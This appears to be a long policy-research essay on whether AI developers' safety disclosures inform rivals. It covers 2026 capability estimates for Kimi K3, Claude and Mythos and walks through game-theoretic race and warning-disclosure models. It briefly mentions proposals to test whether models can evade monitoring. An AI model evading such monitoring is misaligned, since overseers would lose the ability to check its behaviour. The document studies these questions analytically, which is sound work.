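But developers behind the frontier have unreleased models too, and American estimates of those models are mostly guesswork. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought it "quite possible" that Chinese developers had very good private models. He called it arrogant to assume that American models must be the best.

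### Kimi K3 and the American reaction

A product release can change these estimates very quickly. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reports that until July 2026, American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. In April, the US government's testing centre had estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind.

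Moonshot then released Kimi K3. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) in tests by Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. It also finished above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking and cost 40% less. One analyst expected the news to "trigger some code red". Axios wrote that the model put pressure on American developers' prices and valuations, and that tougher safety rules could slow American companies just as China was speeding up.

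By Raschka's method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, so the lead had shrunk but not disappeared. Arena's rankings don't contradict this, because a model can please users and excel at one kind of coding while trailing on a wider set of tests. The government's April estimate doesn't either, since it was about a different company's model. American readers drew these conclusions, including the exaggerated ones, from a product that anyone could try. They were alarmed without a system card, though one might have added detail.

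### What outsiders got wrong about training

It is much harder to tell from outside how a developer trained a model. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published some of the company's training data. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), he also disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had typically overestimated the number.

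Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing, was one of them. He had estimated that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, using about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and had checked this against the likely profit on running them. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, he halved his estimate of the number of chips and cut his estimate of the models' size by about a third. He also pointed out that "most" would allow the Mythos and Fable models to have used more.

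These errors matter to a follower with few chips, which might have thought the frontier was out of reach. BackslashN worried that the lower figure undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. The lower figure also means many Claude models may fall below the 10^26 threshold in California's law, in which case Anthropic would be publishing their system cards voluntarily.

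*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is mainly about pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI had published its own losses in November and proposed that developers use them to set shared limits on progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

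Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. A rival that only used OpenAI's products could see that they were improving, but not how much of the improvement came from pretraining. Both companies' data also included an unreleased model.

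A loss curve is still a poor guide to who is ahead. Each company measures loss on its own text, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Later training can also improve a model greatly without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which have almost identical losses but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. He therefore wants developers to also track capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures for models that outsiders can't use.

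### Checking the claims about Mythos

Outsiders can partly check a developer's statements about a restricted model. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws, sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many of the same tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compares each model with the trend since early 2025.

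Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The sceptics had relied partly on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the older tests were also so easy for both models that they hid the difference.

This supports Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws, but the evidence on finding them is weaker. Epoch AI had no sufficiently hard benchmark for that skill, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations had publicly recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A rival watching the same records could have noticed the rise but would have struggled to explain it, because Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for defenders to search their software, and older models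 might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview had found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

The check wasn't fully independent of Anthropic. AISI and other outside groups produced many of the scores, but they needed access to the model, and Anthropic supplied some of the others. The check also came late, since Epoch AI didn't publish until 11 June, about nine weeks after the system card for Mythos Preview and two days after Claude Fable 5 became publicly available. A rival that waited for confirmation would have had better evidence but no early notice.

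### Which readers gain most

A rival learns the most from a safety paper about things customers can't measure: how the developer uses its models internally, how fast its research is going, and what its unreleased models can do. The paper adds little about how capable a model already on sale is, because a rival can test that as a customer.

How much a safety paper adds also depends on who reads it. The leading American developers hire from the same pool and have strong internal models to compare with. Their models are also close in capability. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini was the closest it had been to the frontier since February. These companies could probably guess much of what a competitor's safety paper contains.

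A Chinese company that hires few people from American laboratories would learn more from the safety papers, unless its government's spies had already obtained the same information. It may also be less able to use what it learns, because it may lack the chips to build a stronger model even if it knows that a rival has one. Kaplan's figure for computing power is an exception, because it suggests that such a company needs fewer chips than it thought.

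## Race models in which rivals' capabilities are known or hidden

A formal race model can isolate the effect of information. The modeller keeps the rivals, the prize and the danger the same, changes only what each side knows, and works out whether a disaster becomes more likely. Such a model can't predict how a particular company will react to a system card.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets up a simple model that several later papers extend. Teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and decides how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. The losing teams' safety levels don't affect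 this risk.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 minus the team's enmity toward that rival. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

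Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. They found that disaster was least likely when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. When enmity was high, disaster was most likely when every team knew every other team's capability. They called this "the curse of too much information". If they are right, publishing capability scores could make disaster more likely when enmity is high.

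### Adding luck to the race

In this model, the team with the best score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this assumption was too strong because research depends partly on luck. Their model has two states competing for a powerful and dangerous military technology, and it includes the earlier model as a special case.

Each state has a capability x, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its performance k is x − s. The chance that state i beats state j is

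P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)).

Here e is the constant 2.718, and m is decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning whatever either does. When m is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

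With enmity written as η, state i's expected payoff is

s_i × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × s_j × P(j wins).

Going from no safety to full safety lowers a state's performance by one unit, which is easier to understand as time. If full safety would delay a developer by six months, one unit is six months of progress, and μ = 4 means that the rivals' capabilities could be up to two years apart. A larger μ makes differences in capability matter more and skimping on safety matter less.

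Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. Enmity can be high because two states are bitter rivals or because the technology would give the winner a great deal of power. Few states would take large risks to develop a slightly better tank, even against an enemy.

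### Working out the risk when the better performer always wins

The effect of information is easiest to calculate when m is infinite. When μ = 4 and η = 0.9, for example, capabilities vary widely and each side regards losing as nearly as bad as a disaster.

Under no information, neither side knows even its own capability. Both are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each has a 50% chance of winning. Suppose one side cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth ηs, so it gains ηsε/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the extra risk of ε in those cases lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(2η), or about 2.2 in this example. Safety can't go above 1, so the loss is always larger than the gain. Both sides therefore choose full safety, and the risk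 of disaster is zero.

Under private information, each side knows its own capability but not its rival's. In equilibrium, a side with capability x chooses safety of x/(1+η), up to the maximum of 1. To check this, suppose that both sides follow the rule and one of them considers a cut of ε:

- The more capable side wins, so a side with capability x wins with probability x/μ. Running the extra risk in those races costs it εx/μ.
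- The cut also lets it overtake some stronger rivals. Stronger rivals choose more safety, so one extra unit of capability gives them only η/(1+η) units of extra performance. The cut therefore takes it past rivals up to ε(1+η)/η more capable than itself.
- Each such victory is worth ηs, so the expected gain is ε(1+η)s/μ.

The gain equals the loss when s = x/(1+η), which confirms the rule. In the example, a side with a capability of 1.9 or more chooses full safety, and weaker sides choose less than full safety.

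The risk of disaster is the winner's chance of causing one, averaged over all possible winners. The higher of the two capabilities, x, has density 2x/μ², so the risk is the integral of (1 − x/(1+η)) × 2x/μ² from 0 to 1+η. This equals (1+η)²/(3μ²), or 7.5%.

Under public information, both sides know both capabilities. Suppose the leader chooses safety s and the follower trails by a gap Δ. If the follower accepts defeat, it gets (1−η)s. To win, it must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which is also its payoff from winning. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two payoffs are equal, at s = Δ/η. Above that level, the follower would do better by cutting its safety and overtaking. If the gap is at least η, the leader can choose full safety.

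The gap Δ between two rivals' capabilities has density 2(μ−Δ)/μ². Integrating (1 − Δ/η) × 2(μ−Δ)/μ² from 0 to η gives a risk of η/μ − η²/(3μ²), or 20.8%. Bova and colleagues give the same safety rule and an equivalent formula for the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues' method also covers more than two teams. The last column of the table gives its results for five teams with the same μ and enmity.

| What each side knows | Winner's safety with two sides | Risk with two sides | Risk with five sides |
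|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | min(1, μ/(2η)) | 0% | 11.1% |
| Only its own | min(1, x/(1+η)) | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| Everyone's | min(1, gap/η) | 20.8% | 42.0% |

When μ is 4, adding teams makes the race more dangerous in all three settings. If μ is 10, however, going from two teams to five reduces the risk under private information from 1.2% to 0.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

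### Why knowing the gap can help or hurt

Public information has two opposite effects, and both can be seen in individual pairs of rivals. Suppose the leader has a capability of 2.4 and the follower 2.3. With private information, the leader chooses full safety because it knows it is strong but not that a rival is close behind. With public information, it knows its lead is only 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.11, which raises the chance of disaster from zero to 89%. If one unit of capability equals six months, that lead is less than three weeks.

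Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0 and the follower 0.1. With private information, the leader knows that it is fairly weak and fears that its rival is stronger, so it chooses a safety level of 0.53 and runs a 47% risk. With public information, it learns that it is far enough ahead to choose full safety, which eliminates the risk.

In the example, the harmful effect is larger because close races are more common than races between two weak sides. Two randomly chosen rivals are within 0.9 of each other about 40% of the time, while both have capabilities below 1.9 about 23% of the time. The relative difference grows as capabilities spread out. Doubling μ to 8 cuts the public-information risk by about half, to 10.8%, and the private-information risk by three-quarters, to 1.9%.

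Comparing the two formulas gives the condition for public information to be riskier:

μ > ((1+η)² + η²) / (3η).

Emery-Xu and colleagues' journal article prints (1+η)³ where the condition given here has (1+η)². The cube appears to be an error, because the paper's equilibrium strategies lead to the square. Both versions give the same answer at μ = 4, but not at μ = 2.5, where the risk is 31.7% with public information and 19.3% with private information. The printed condition gets this order wrong, because it puts the public-information risk higher only when μ is above 2.84. The corrected condition applies only when μ is at least 1+η. Below that, even the strongest possible side wouldn't choose full safety under private information, and the risk formula changes.

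Low enmity can also make public information safer than private information. At μ = 2 and η = 0.2, the risk is 9.7% with public information and 12% with private information. A side that doesn't much mind losing won't take large risks to stay ahead of a close rival, so openness mainly reassures weak leaders. Armstrong and colleagues noted this exception and suggested encouraging teams to share more when capability differences and enmity are both low. They suggested secrecy when either is high, but warned that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

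### How decisive the race has to be

When luck also affects who wins, cutting safety improves a side's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and both sides become more careful. As m approaches zero, both choose full safety whether information is public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9. Private information was riskier than public information when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and less risky above that. A race with m = 6 is quite decisive. If two sides are equally capable and one gives up all safety while the other keeps full safety, the reckless side wins more than 99% of the time, compared with 88% at m = 2.

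The switching point depends on μ and η. In this example, public information is not much worse even when m is infinite, where the formulas give a risk of about 49.5% in both settings, compared with 20% when nobody knows any capabilities. The simulated public-information risk rises steeply with m, then falls slightly once m is above 20. The private-information risk keeps rising, so it eventually catches up.

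The order switches because luck influences a state more when it knows it is in a close race. Suppose two states know they are equal, and both choose safety level s. If one cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning is worth ηs. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The two effects balance at s = 2/(mη). With η = 0.9, equal rivals choose a safety level of 0.11 when m is 20, 0.37 when it is 6, and full safety when it is about 2.2 or less. Under private information, a state is usually racing a noticeably stronger or weaker rival, so a modest amount of luck barely changes its chances, and it raises its safety more slowly.

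In a plain-language summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager say that moderate uncertainty is enough to make even close rivals unwilling to enter a dangerous race to the bottom. This is more optimistic than their model, in which equal rivals choose a safety level of only 0.44 at m = 5, below the switching point. Openness is better than secrecy there, but the race is still very dangerous. They also argue that leading AI companies publish capability results and continue to invest in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict. This is weak evidence, because customers, regulators and staff also give companies reasons to invest in safety, and the model leaves these out.

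Nobody has a good estimate of m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is hard to quantify and suggest using how quickly and confidently states expect research to progress as a rough guide. In 2023 they gave excitement about language models as an example of hype that might make states take needless risks, and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Rapid progress since then has made that example less convincing. By their guide, it is also a reason to think that developers now see the race as more decisive, which makes the case for openness weaker than it looked in 2023.

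In the model, a race is decisive if a developer believes that a little less safety work would make it much more likely to win. Fast progress alone doesn't make a race decisive, because a field can advance quickly while the lead passes unpredictably between companies.

### The cliff in the pessimistic result

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 essay on the forum LessWrong, traces the pessimistic result to a "cliff" in the payoffs. When the better performer always wins, a side that is just behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory with a tiny cut in safety. The cut is therefore always worthwhile, and the rival then has the same reason to make another.

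The essay replaces the cliff with a smooth chance of winning and works out when a side should move resources from safety to capabilities. It should do so only if

The percentage fall in the chance of a safe outcome, divided by the percentage rise in the chance of winning, is less than the share of the value lost if the rival wins.

Suppose cutting safety work would reduce a developer's chance of building a safe system by 5% and increase its chance of winning by 4%. The ratio of the safety loss to the gain in winning is 1.25. The developer should make the cut only if this ratio is smaller than the fraction of its own victory's value that it would lose if a rival won. That fraction can't exceed 1 as long as the rival's victory is better than a disaster, so the developer should keep its safety work. If the same 4% gain reduced safety by only 1%, the ratio would be 0.25, and the developer should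 make the cut if a rival's victory would be worth less than three quarters as much to it as its own. A very careful rival makes the cut less attractive, because losing to that rival is less likely to end in disaster.

On this view, hiding capabilities made the original race safer mainly because uncertainty about the rival made the change from losing to winning less abrupt. One reader of the essay concluded that extra information is probably harmless in reality, because developers are unsure who will win anyway and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value.

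The essay is right that the cliff drives the most extreme results, such as two equal sides choosing no safety at all when m is infinite. But the reader's conclusion goes too far, because when Emery-Xu and colleagues removed the cliff, public information was still more dangerous in their example once m was above about 6. A steep slope can have nearly the same effect as a cliff, so we can't judge how much the objection matters without some idea of how steep the slope is in AI.

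Enmity in the model is lower when the runner-up loses less, for example because it keeps many of its customers. Bova and colleagues study one way to lower it, in which firms promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI. The firms then compete for a smaller private prize, so they can take more precautions. If such a promise reduced enmity from 0.9 to 0.5 in the example with μ = 4 and infinite m, the risk under public information would fall from 20.8% to 12.0%. That is still higher than the 7.5% risk under private information with the original enmity.

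Another reader objected that companies earn money and influence each time they build a slightly stronger model, so modeling hundreds of small races would be more realistic than modeling one race with a single finish. The objection also applies to Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, because its states choose a level of safety once and then find out who has won.

### Publication informs only one side

None of the three information settings describes what happens when a developer publishes a safety paper. The zero risk under no information is a particularly misleading comparison, because it requires that no side knows its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were close to this, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. A company that has run hundreds of tests on a frontier model knows much more about its own capability,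 even if it keeps the results secret.

Realistically, each developer starts out knowing only its own capability (private information) or somewhat more, because it can test any model its rivals sell. Publishing research then reveals a developer's capability to its rivals without revealing theirs.

The papers don't solve this one-sided case. A rough calculation with μ = 4, η = 0.9 and infinite m gives some idea of what might happen. Suppose that the author publishes its exact capability but goes on choosing safety as if nothing had changed. The reader now knows what performance it has to beat, and its response depends on its position:

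- A reader that is far behind finds that it can't win, or that winning would require too much risk. It accepts defeat, and the risk stays the same.
- A reader that is slightly behind cuts its safety just enough to overtake. If the author's capability is 1.8 and the reader's is 1.7, the author would have won with a 5% risk of disaster. The reader now wins with a 15% risk.
- A reader that is ahead discovers that it has room for more safety. If the author's capability is 0.5 and the reader's is 1.0, the reader raises its safety from 0.53 to 0.76, and the risk falls from 47% to 24%.

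Averaged over all pairs of capabilities, the risk is about 12.7%, between the figures for private information (7.5%) and public information (20.8%). This average reflects only the rival's first response, not an equilibrium. A developer that expected a close rival to react this way might cut its own safety before publishing, or not publish. Real safety papers reveal capability much less precisely than this calculation assumes, and often give only a lower bound.

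The calculation suggests that publications are most concerning when they reveal a narrow lead that the rival didn't know about. A paper by a follower can reassure the leader, and a paper by a distant leader may change very little. The leading American companies probably know too much about each other for such a surprise to happen often. It is more likely to happen to a follower that has worse sources but is close enough behind to overtake.

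The finding that a distant follower can do no harm is partly an artefact of the model, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's safety matters, since real races involve repeated tests and a lagging side can have an accident. The more the loser's safety mattered, the higher the risk, whatever the two sides knew, because each side received less of the benefit of its own precautions and so took fewer. In this version, a follower that learns it is hopelessly behind still needs a reason to be careful.

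### When a wider gap is more dangerous

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a wider known gap is never more dangerous than a narrower one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reached a different answer in *Safety Not Guaranteed* by letting the race continue over time. Their model covers how rivals respond to a known gap, but it doesn't compare openness with secrecy, because each side always knows how far the other has got.

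Each side has one of three levels of knowledge, with some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, or deploy a version of the technology that is no more powerful than its knowledge allows. Deploying the most powerful version it can build is riskier than deploying a weaker one that it understands better. At the third level, a side has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. If there is a disaster, both sides get −1. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity.

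A race can become safer when the follower catches up. Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the follower is at level 1. The follower has only a crude version, which it can deploy only at the limit of its understanding. In one of the paper's examples, deploying at the limit has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, while holding back by one level reduces the chance to 1%. If the follower reaches level 2, it can deploy something as powerful as the crude version at the lower risk.

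This happens only if the follower would otherwise have gambled, which requires both high enmity and a crude version with a decent chance of winning. If enmity is moderate or the crude version is nearly useless, the follower waits, and the danger comes when it catches up and both sides begin to deploy. At very low enmity, both may wait until the technology is safe. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a race, where the runner with the most reason to cheat is one who is some way behind but still close enough to win by cheating. Runners far behind give up, and those level with each other have a chance of winning honestly.

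A follower that learns it is behind won't necessarily become more cautious. If it has a usable system and would hate to lose, it may respond by deploying early, and the leader may then deploy early too, to finish the race before the follower causes a disaster. A follower that learns it is nearly level might decide to wait. When there are several equilibria, these results describe the least dangerous one, so actual rivals could behave worse. The model also has only three levels of knowledge, so it can't be used to estimate how many months behind a dangerous follower would be.

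The models' results also differ partly because only some let a side wait to see what its rival does. In the one-off races it can't, so knowing the rival's position only helps it choose how much risk to take now. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can respond to each other over time, hidden internal capabilities make it harder to keep development slow.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making the most powerful version of a technology safer can tempt a side to deploy it when it would otherwise have chosen a weaker version or waited. In their example with an enmity of 0.3, both sides deploy the most powerful version they can whenever its risk is below about 17%. Above about 20%, an equilibrium exists in which both sides hold back until one of them masters the technology or the follower catches up. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely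 overall. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to outweigh this effect.

When enmity is high, states may already be willing to deploy their most powerful systems, in which case making those systems safer simply reduces the danger. High enmity therefore strengthens the case for sharing a safety method with a rival, even though it makes revealing a narrow lead more dangerous in the one-off races.

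## Models in which a developer chooses whether to publish a warning

The race models fix in advance what each developer knows. In reality, a developer that discovers a danger can keep quiet about it, and a rival can draw conclusions if it publishes a warning. Ding solves for the developer's decision and the rival's inference together. A warning in this model proves only that the danger is real. Unlike the Mythos Preview announcement, it includes no test scores, so the rival has to infer how far the developer has progressed.

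### When a warning leads to pursuit

A developer tests its model and privately learns whether it has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, whether its research is advanced, and how much work publishing would take. "Advanced" means that the developer has reached a milestone but a rival could still catch up. The work includes getting outside validation and removing details that attackers could use.

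A developer can publish a warning only if it has evidence, and even then it can stay silent. If it publishes, defenders respond, for example by patching software, which lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. The developer's rival then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, perhaps by bringing forward a training run. Speeding up raises the chance of such an accident.

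A warning gives the rival a reason for each. It confirms the danger, which makes rushing look riskier, because the rival would suffer from an accident too. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a warning also suggests that the author is advanced, and speeding up pays better when there is a lead to close. The outcome depends on two numbers:

- q is the probability that a developer with evidence of danger is advanced.
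- u is how high that probability must be before speeding up pays, once the danger is confirmed. Suppose that speeding up costs the rival c, that a confirmed danger adds h to this cost, and that the rival gains v_H against an advanced author and v_L against a less advanced one. Then u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

Warnings trigger pursuit some of the time if q is above u, and never otherwise.

In Ding's numerical example, speeding up lowers the rival's payoff by 3, or by 6 if a danger is confirmed. It also raises the payoff by 10 if the developer is advanced, and by nothing if it isn't. After a warning, the rival therefore needs to be at least 60% sure that the developer is advanced before speeding up is worthwhile (u = 0.6). Since 70% of developers with dangerous findings are advanced (q = 0.7), a warning can trigger pursuit. Without any news, the rival would stay at its planned pace, because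 only 22% of all developers are advanced and speeding up would lower its payoff by 1.4 on average.

### Why advanced developers stay silent more often

An advanced developer loses more from being pursued because it has a valuable lead. In the example, it loses 3 and a less advanced developer loses 1. Each developer weighs this loss and its publishing cost against its return from publishing. The publishing cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. The return includes the developer's own benefit from a lower accident risk and any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity.

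Suppose the return is 4. If the rival never responded to warnings, advanced developers and others would both publish a third of their dangerous findings. The rival would then be 70% sure that a warning came from an advanced developer, so it would want to speed up. If it always sped up after a warning, advanced developers would publish only 8% of their dangerous findings and the others 25%. The rival would then be only 44% sure and would lose by speeding up.

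The two sides settle in between, where a warning triggers pursuit 60.6% of the time. Advanced developers publish 18% of their findings and the others 28%, which leaves the rival exactly 60% sure and indifferent between its options. In general, with K_H and K_L for the losses that pursuit inflicts on advanced and less advanced authors, the chance of pursuit is the return divided by

K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u),

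up to a maximum of 1. In the example, the expression equals 6.6.

The rival therefore discounts a voluntary warning as evidence that the developer is advanced. It fully believes the warning about the danger, but is only 60% sure that the developer is advanced, whereas a dangerous finding picked at random would make it 70% sure. Two developers can have the same evidence and the same publishing cost of 3, yet only the less advanced one will publish a warning.

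It is probably more realistic to model several rivals, some of which can speed up easily and do so, than to treat a company's decision as random. Ding shows that most of the results still hold with this change.

Mathematicians have begun to worry about a similar incentive. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted in September, Terence Tao said that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it. He feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions.

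### Rewards for publishing

The table shows the outcomes in Ding's example as the return to the author rises. At 0.75, the only return is the author's own benefit from a safer industry. Higher returns also include an outside reward.

| Author's return from publishing | 0.75 | 2.475 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of findings that advanced developers publish | 3.4% | 11.3% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
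| Share of findings that other developers publish | 5.3% | 17.5% | 28.3% | 50.0% |
| Rival's belief that the author is advanced | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60.9% |
| Chance that a warning triggers pursuit | 11.4% | 37.5% | 60.6% | 100% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.020 | −0.039 | −0.024 | +0.077 |

The baseline accident risk is 3.6%, so all of these changes are small. Ding chose the numbers for illustration, and the direction of each change matters more than its size.

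A warning lowers the accident risk by 3 points through better defences, but any pursuit it triggers adds 4 points. Warnings therefore reduce risk on average if fewer than three quarters of them trigger pursuit, which is the case when the return is below 4.95. At a return of 7, every warning triggers pursuit and raises the accident risk by a net 1 point.

In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce risk when there is no outside reward for publishing. The accident would hurt the developer too, but publishing costs it money and may shrink its lead. If it publishes anyway, it must expect the warning to prevent more harm than the rival's response causes. Ding calls this a revealed-preference guarantee because the developer's willingness to accept these losses is the evidence that the warning helps.

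Real developers rarely meet the condition, because they also publish to attract customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators. A developer that wants the publicity may issue a warning that does more harm than good. The guarantee also fails if the warning protects the developer's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people.

When the return is 1 or less, the example has a second equilibrium in which nobody publishes, because rivals would assume that any developer who did was advanced. Ding argues for setting this equilibrium aside because a less advanced developer would gain from publishing under a wider range of rivals' responses than an advanced one would, so rivals shouldn't assume that a developer who publishes is advanced. A company reading the first warning of its kind may not reason this way.

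In the example, the best outside reward is a modest 1.725, which brings the total return to 2.475 and cuts risk about twice as much as no reward does. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, also favour a moderate subsidy, though for a different reason. In their model, firms with separate evidence about a risky project compete to invest first, and a moderate subsidy works best because it leads them to adopt dissimilar disclosure policies.

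A regulator could easily miss the harm from too large a reward. As the return rises from 0.75 to 4, the warnings remain accurate and the mix of authors doesn't change, but the chance that each warning triggers pursuit rises more than fivefold. The regulator would have to watch rivals' training schedules and know what they had planned before the warning to notice this.

### Compulsory publication

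If the law required developers to publish every dangerous finding, rivals would have no reason to discount a warning. They would be 70% sure that the developer that published it was advanced, and all of them would speed up. In the example, accident risk would rise by 0.2 percentage points.

But the result depends on how much defenders reduce the risk. Suppose a warning lowered the accident risk by 5 percentage points instead of 3, while pursuit still raised it by 4. Every warning would then reduce the risk on balance, even if pursuit were certain. Compulsory publication would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.06 for voluntary warnings without a reward, because developers would otherwise withhold most of their findings. The case for compulsion is therefore strongest for dangers that defenders can address quickly, such as a flaw with a known fix.

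A rule that makes publication compulsory may also change what developers look for, because having to publish whatever they find gives them a reason to run fewer tests. The model does not account for this effect because it assumes the tests are fixed.

A 2007 American law that made companies publish detailed results of clinical trials offers some evidence on compulsory disclosure. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, found that drug developers then suspended significantly more projects and started fewer new ones. They attribute this to learning from other firms' results. The law covered failed trials as well as successful ones, as a later version of the paper (2024) points out, so companies could no longer choose what to reveal.

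This is reassuring about the direction of the response, but the comparison with AI is loose. Competitors learn from a failed trial that an approach doesn't work, while a dangerous finding in an AI model often means that an approach has worked very well.

Existing AI laws are some way from full compulsion. California's allows redactions, so a developer still has some choice about what a rival sees.

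### Adding a confidential channel

Ding next lets the developer report privately to some of the defenders. The rival can't see these reports. The reports reach fewer people, so each lowers the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, but the developer earns the same outside reward for them.

When the return from public warnings is 4, adding the option to report privately cuts the chance of pursuit after each public warning from 60.6% to 8.3%. With that option, publishing gives a developer only 0.25 more than reporting privately. Pursuit lowers an advanced developer's payoff by 3, so such a developer will publish only if the chance of pursuit is at most 0.25/3, or 8.3%. If the chance were higher, every advanced developer would report privately, and the rival would realise that public warnings came only from developers with little worth pursuing.

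About a third of the advanced developers that report their findings do so privately. The rival is still 60% sure that a developer that publishes a warning is advanced. Developers of both kinds report more of their findings, and the reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 percentage points to 0.159. A private channel alone would reduce the risk by 0.125 points, so most of the improvement comes from allowing private reports.

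The improvement depends heavily on the reward. With no outside reward, the extra channel reduces the chance of pursuit only from 11.4% to 8.3%, and the reduction in accident risk grows only from 0.020 percentage points to 0.024. If the reward is publicity, a private report doesn't earn it. Going public would then be worth 3.5 more than reporting privately, so no developer would use the channel and the chance of pursuit would stay at 60.6%. A government that wants developers to report privately therefore has to offer them a reward that doesn't depend on publicity.

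Ding also assumes that private reports never leak. A warning to dozens of software companies would be hard to keep from a competitor, especially if that competitor is also a defender, as large AI companies often are.

### Warnings that come with test scores

Real system cards report capabilities directly. Ding leaves scores out to isolate what a rival can infer from the warning alone, but readers can use the example to work out roughly what including them would change.

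If every warning revealed whether its author was advanced, the rival would always pursue an advanced author and never a less advanced one. At a return of 4, accident risk would fall by 0.048 percentage points, about twice as much as with warnings alone. At a return of 7, it would fall by 0.058 points, whereas warnings alone would raise it by 0.077. The added information reduces risk because it stops rivals from chasing developers that aren't ahead.

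Developers would probably include the scores voluntarily. Those with modest results would want to show that they had made no advance worth pursuing, so omitting the scores would reveal that a developer was advanced.

The drawback is that advanced developers would report fewer of their dangerous findings, 8% instead of 18% at a return of 4. In the model, a warning is equally useful whoever issues it, but in practice the most advanced AI systems probably have the most serious dangers, and defenders would hear about fewer of those dangers.

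In the model, requiring developers to publish all dangerous findings with scores would lower risk by 0.04 percentage points, whereas requiring warnings without scores raised it by 0.2 points. But if developers also had to publish scores for AI models in which they had found no danger, rivals would chase some of those developers too, and risk would instead rise by 0.04 points. Fairly small changes to the rule can determine whether risk rises or falls, so the model isn't enough to judge whether any particular kind of disclosure law is wise. It does suggest that a law should treat evidence of danger separately from routine performance results.

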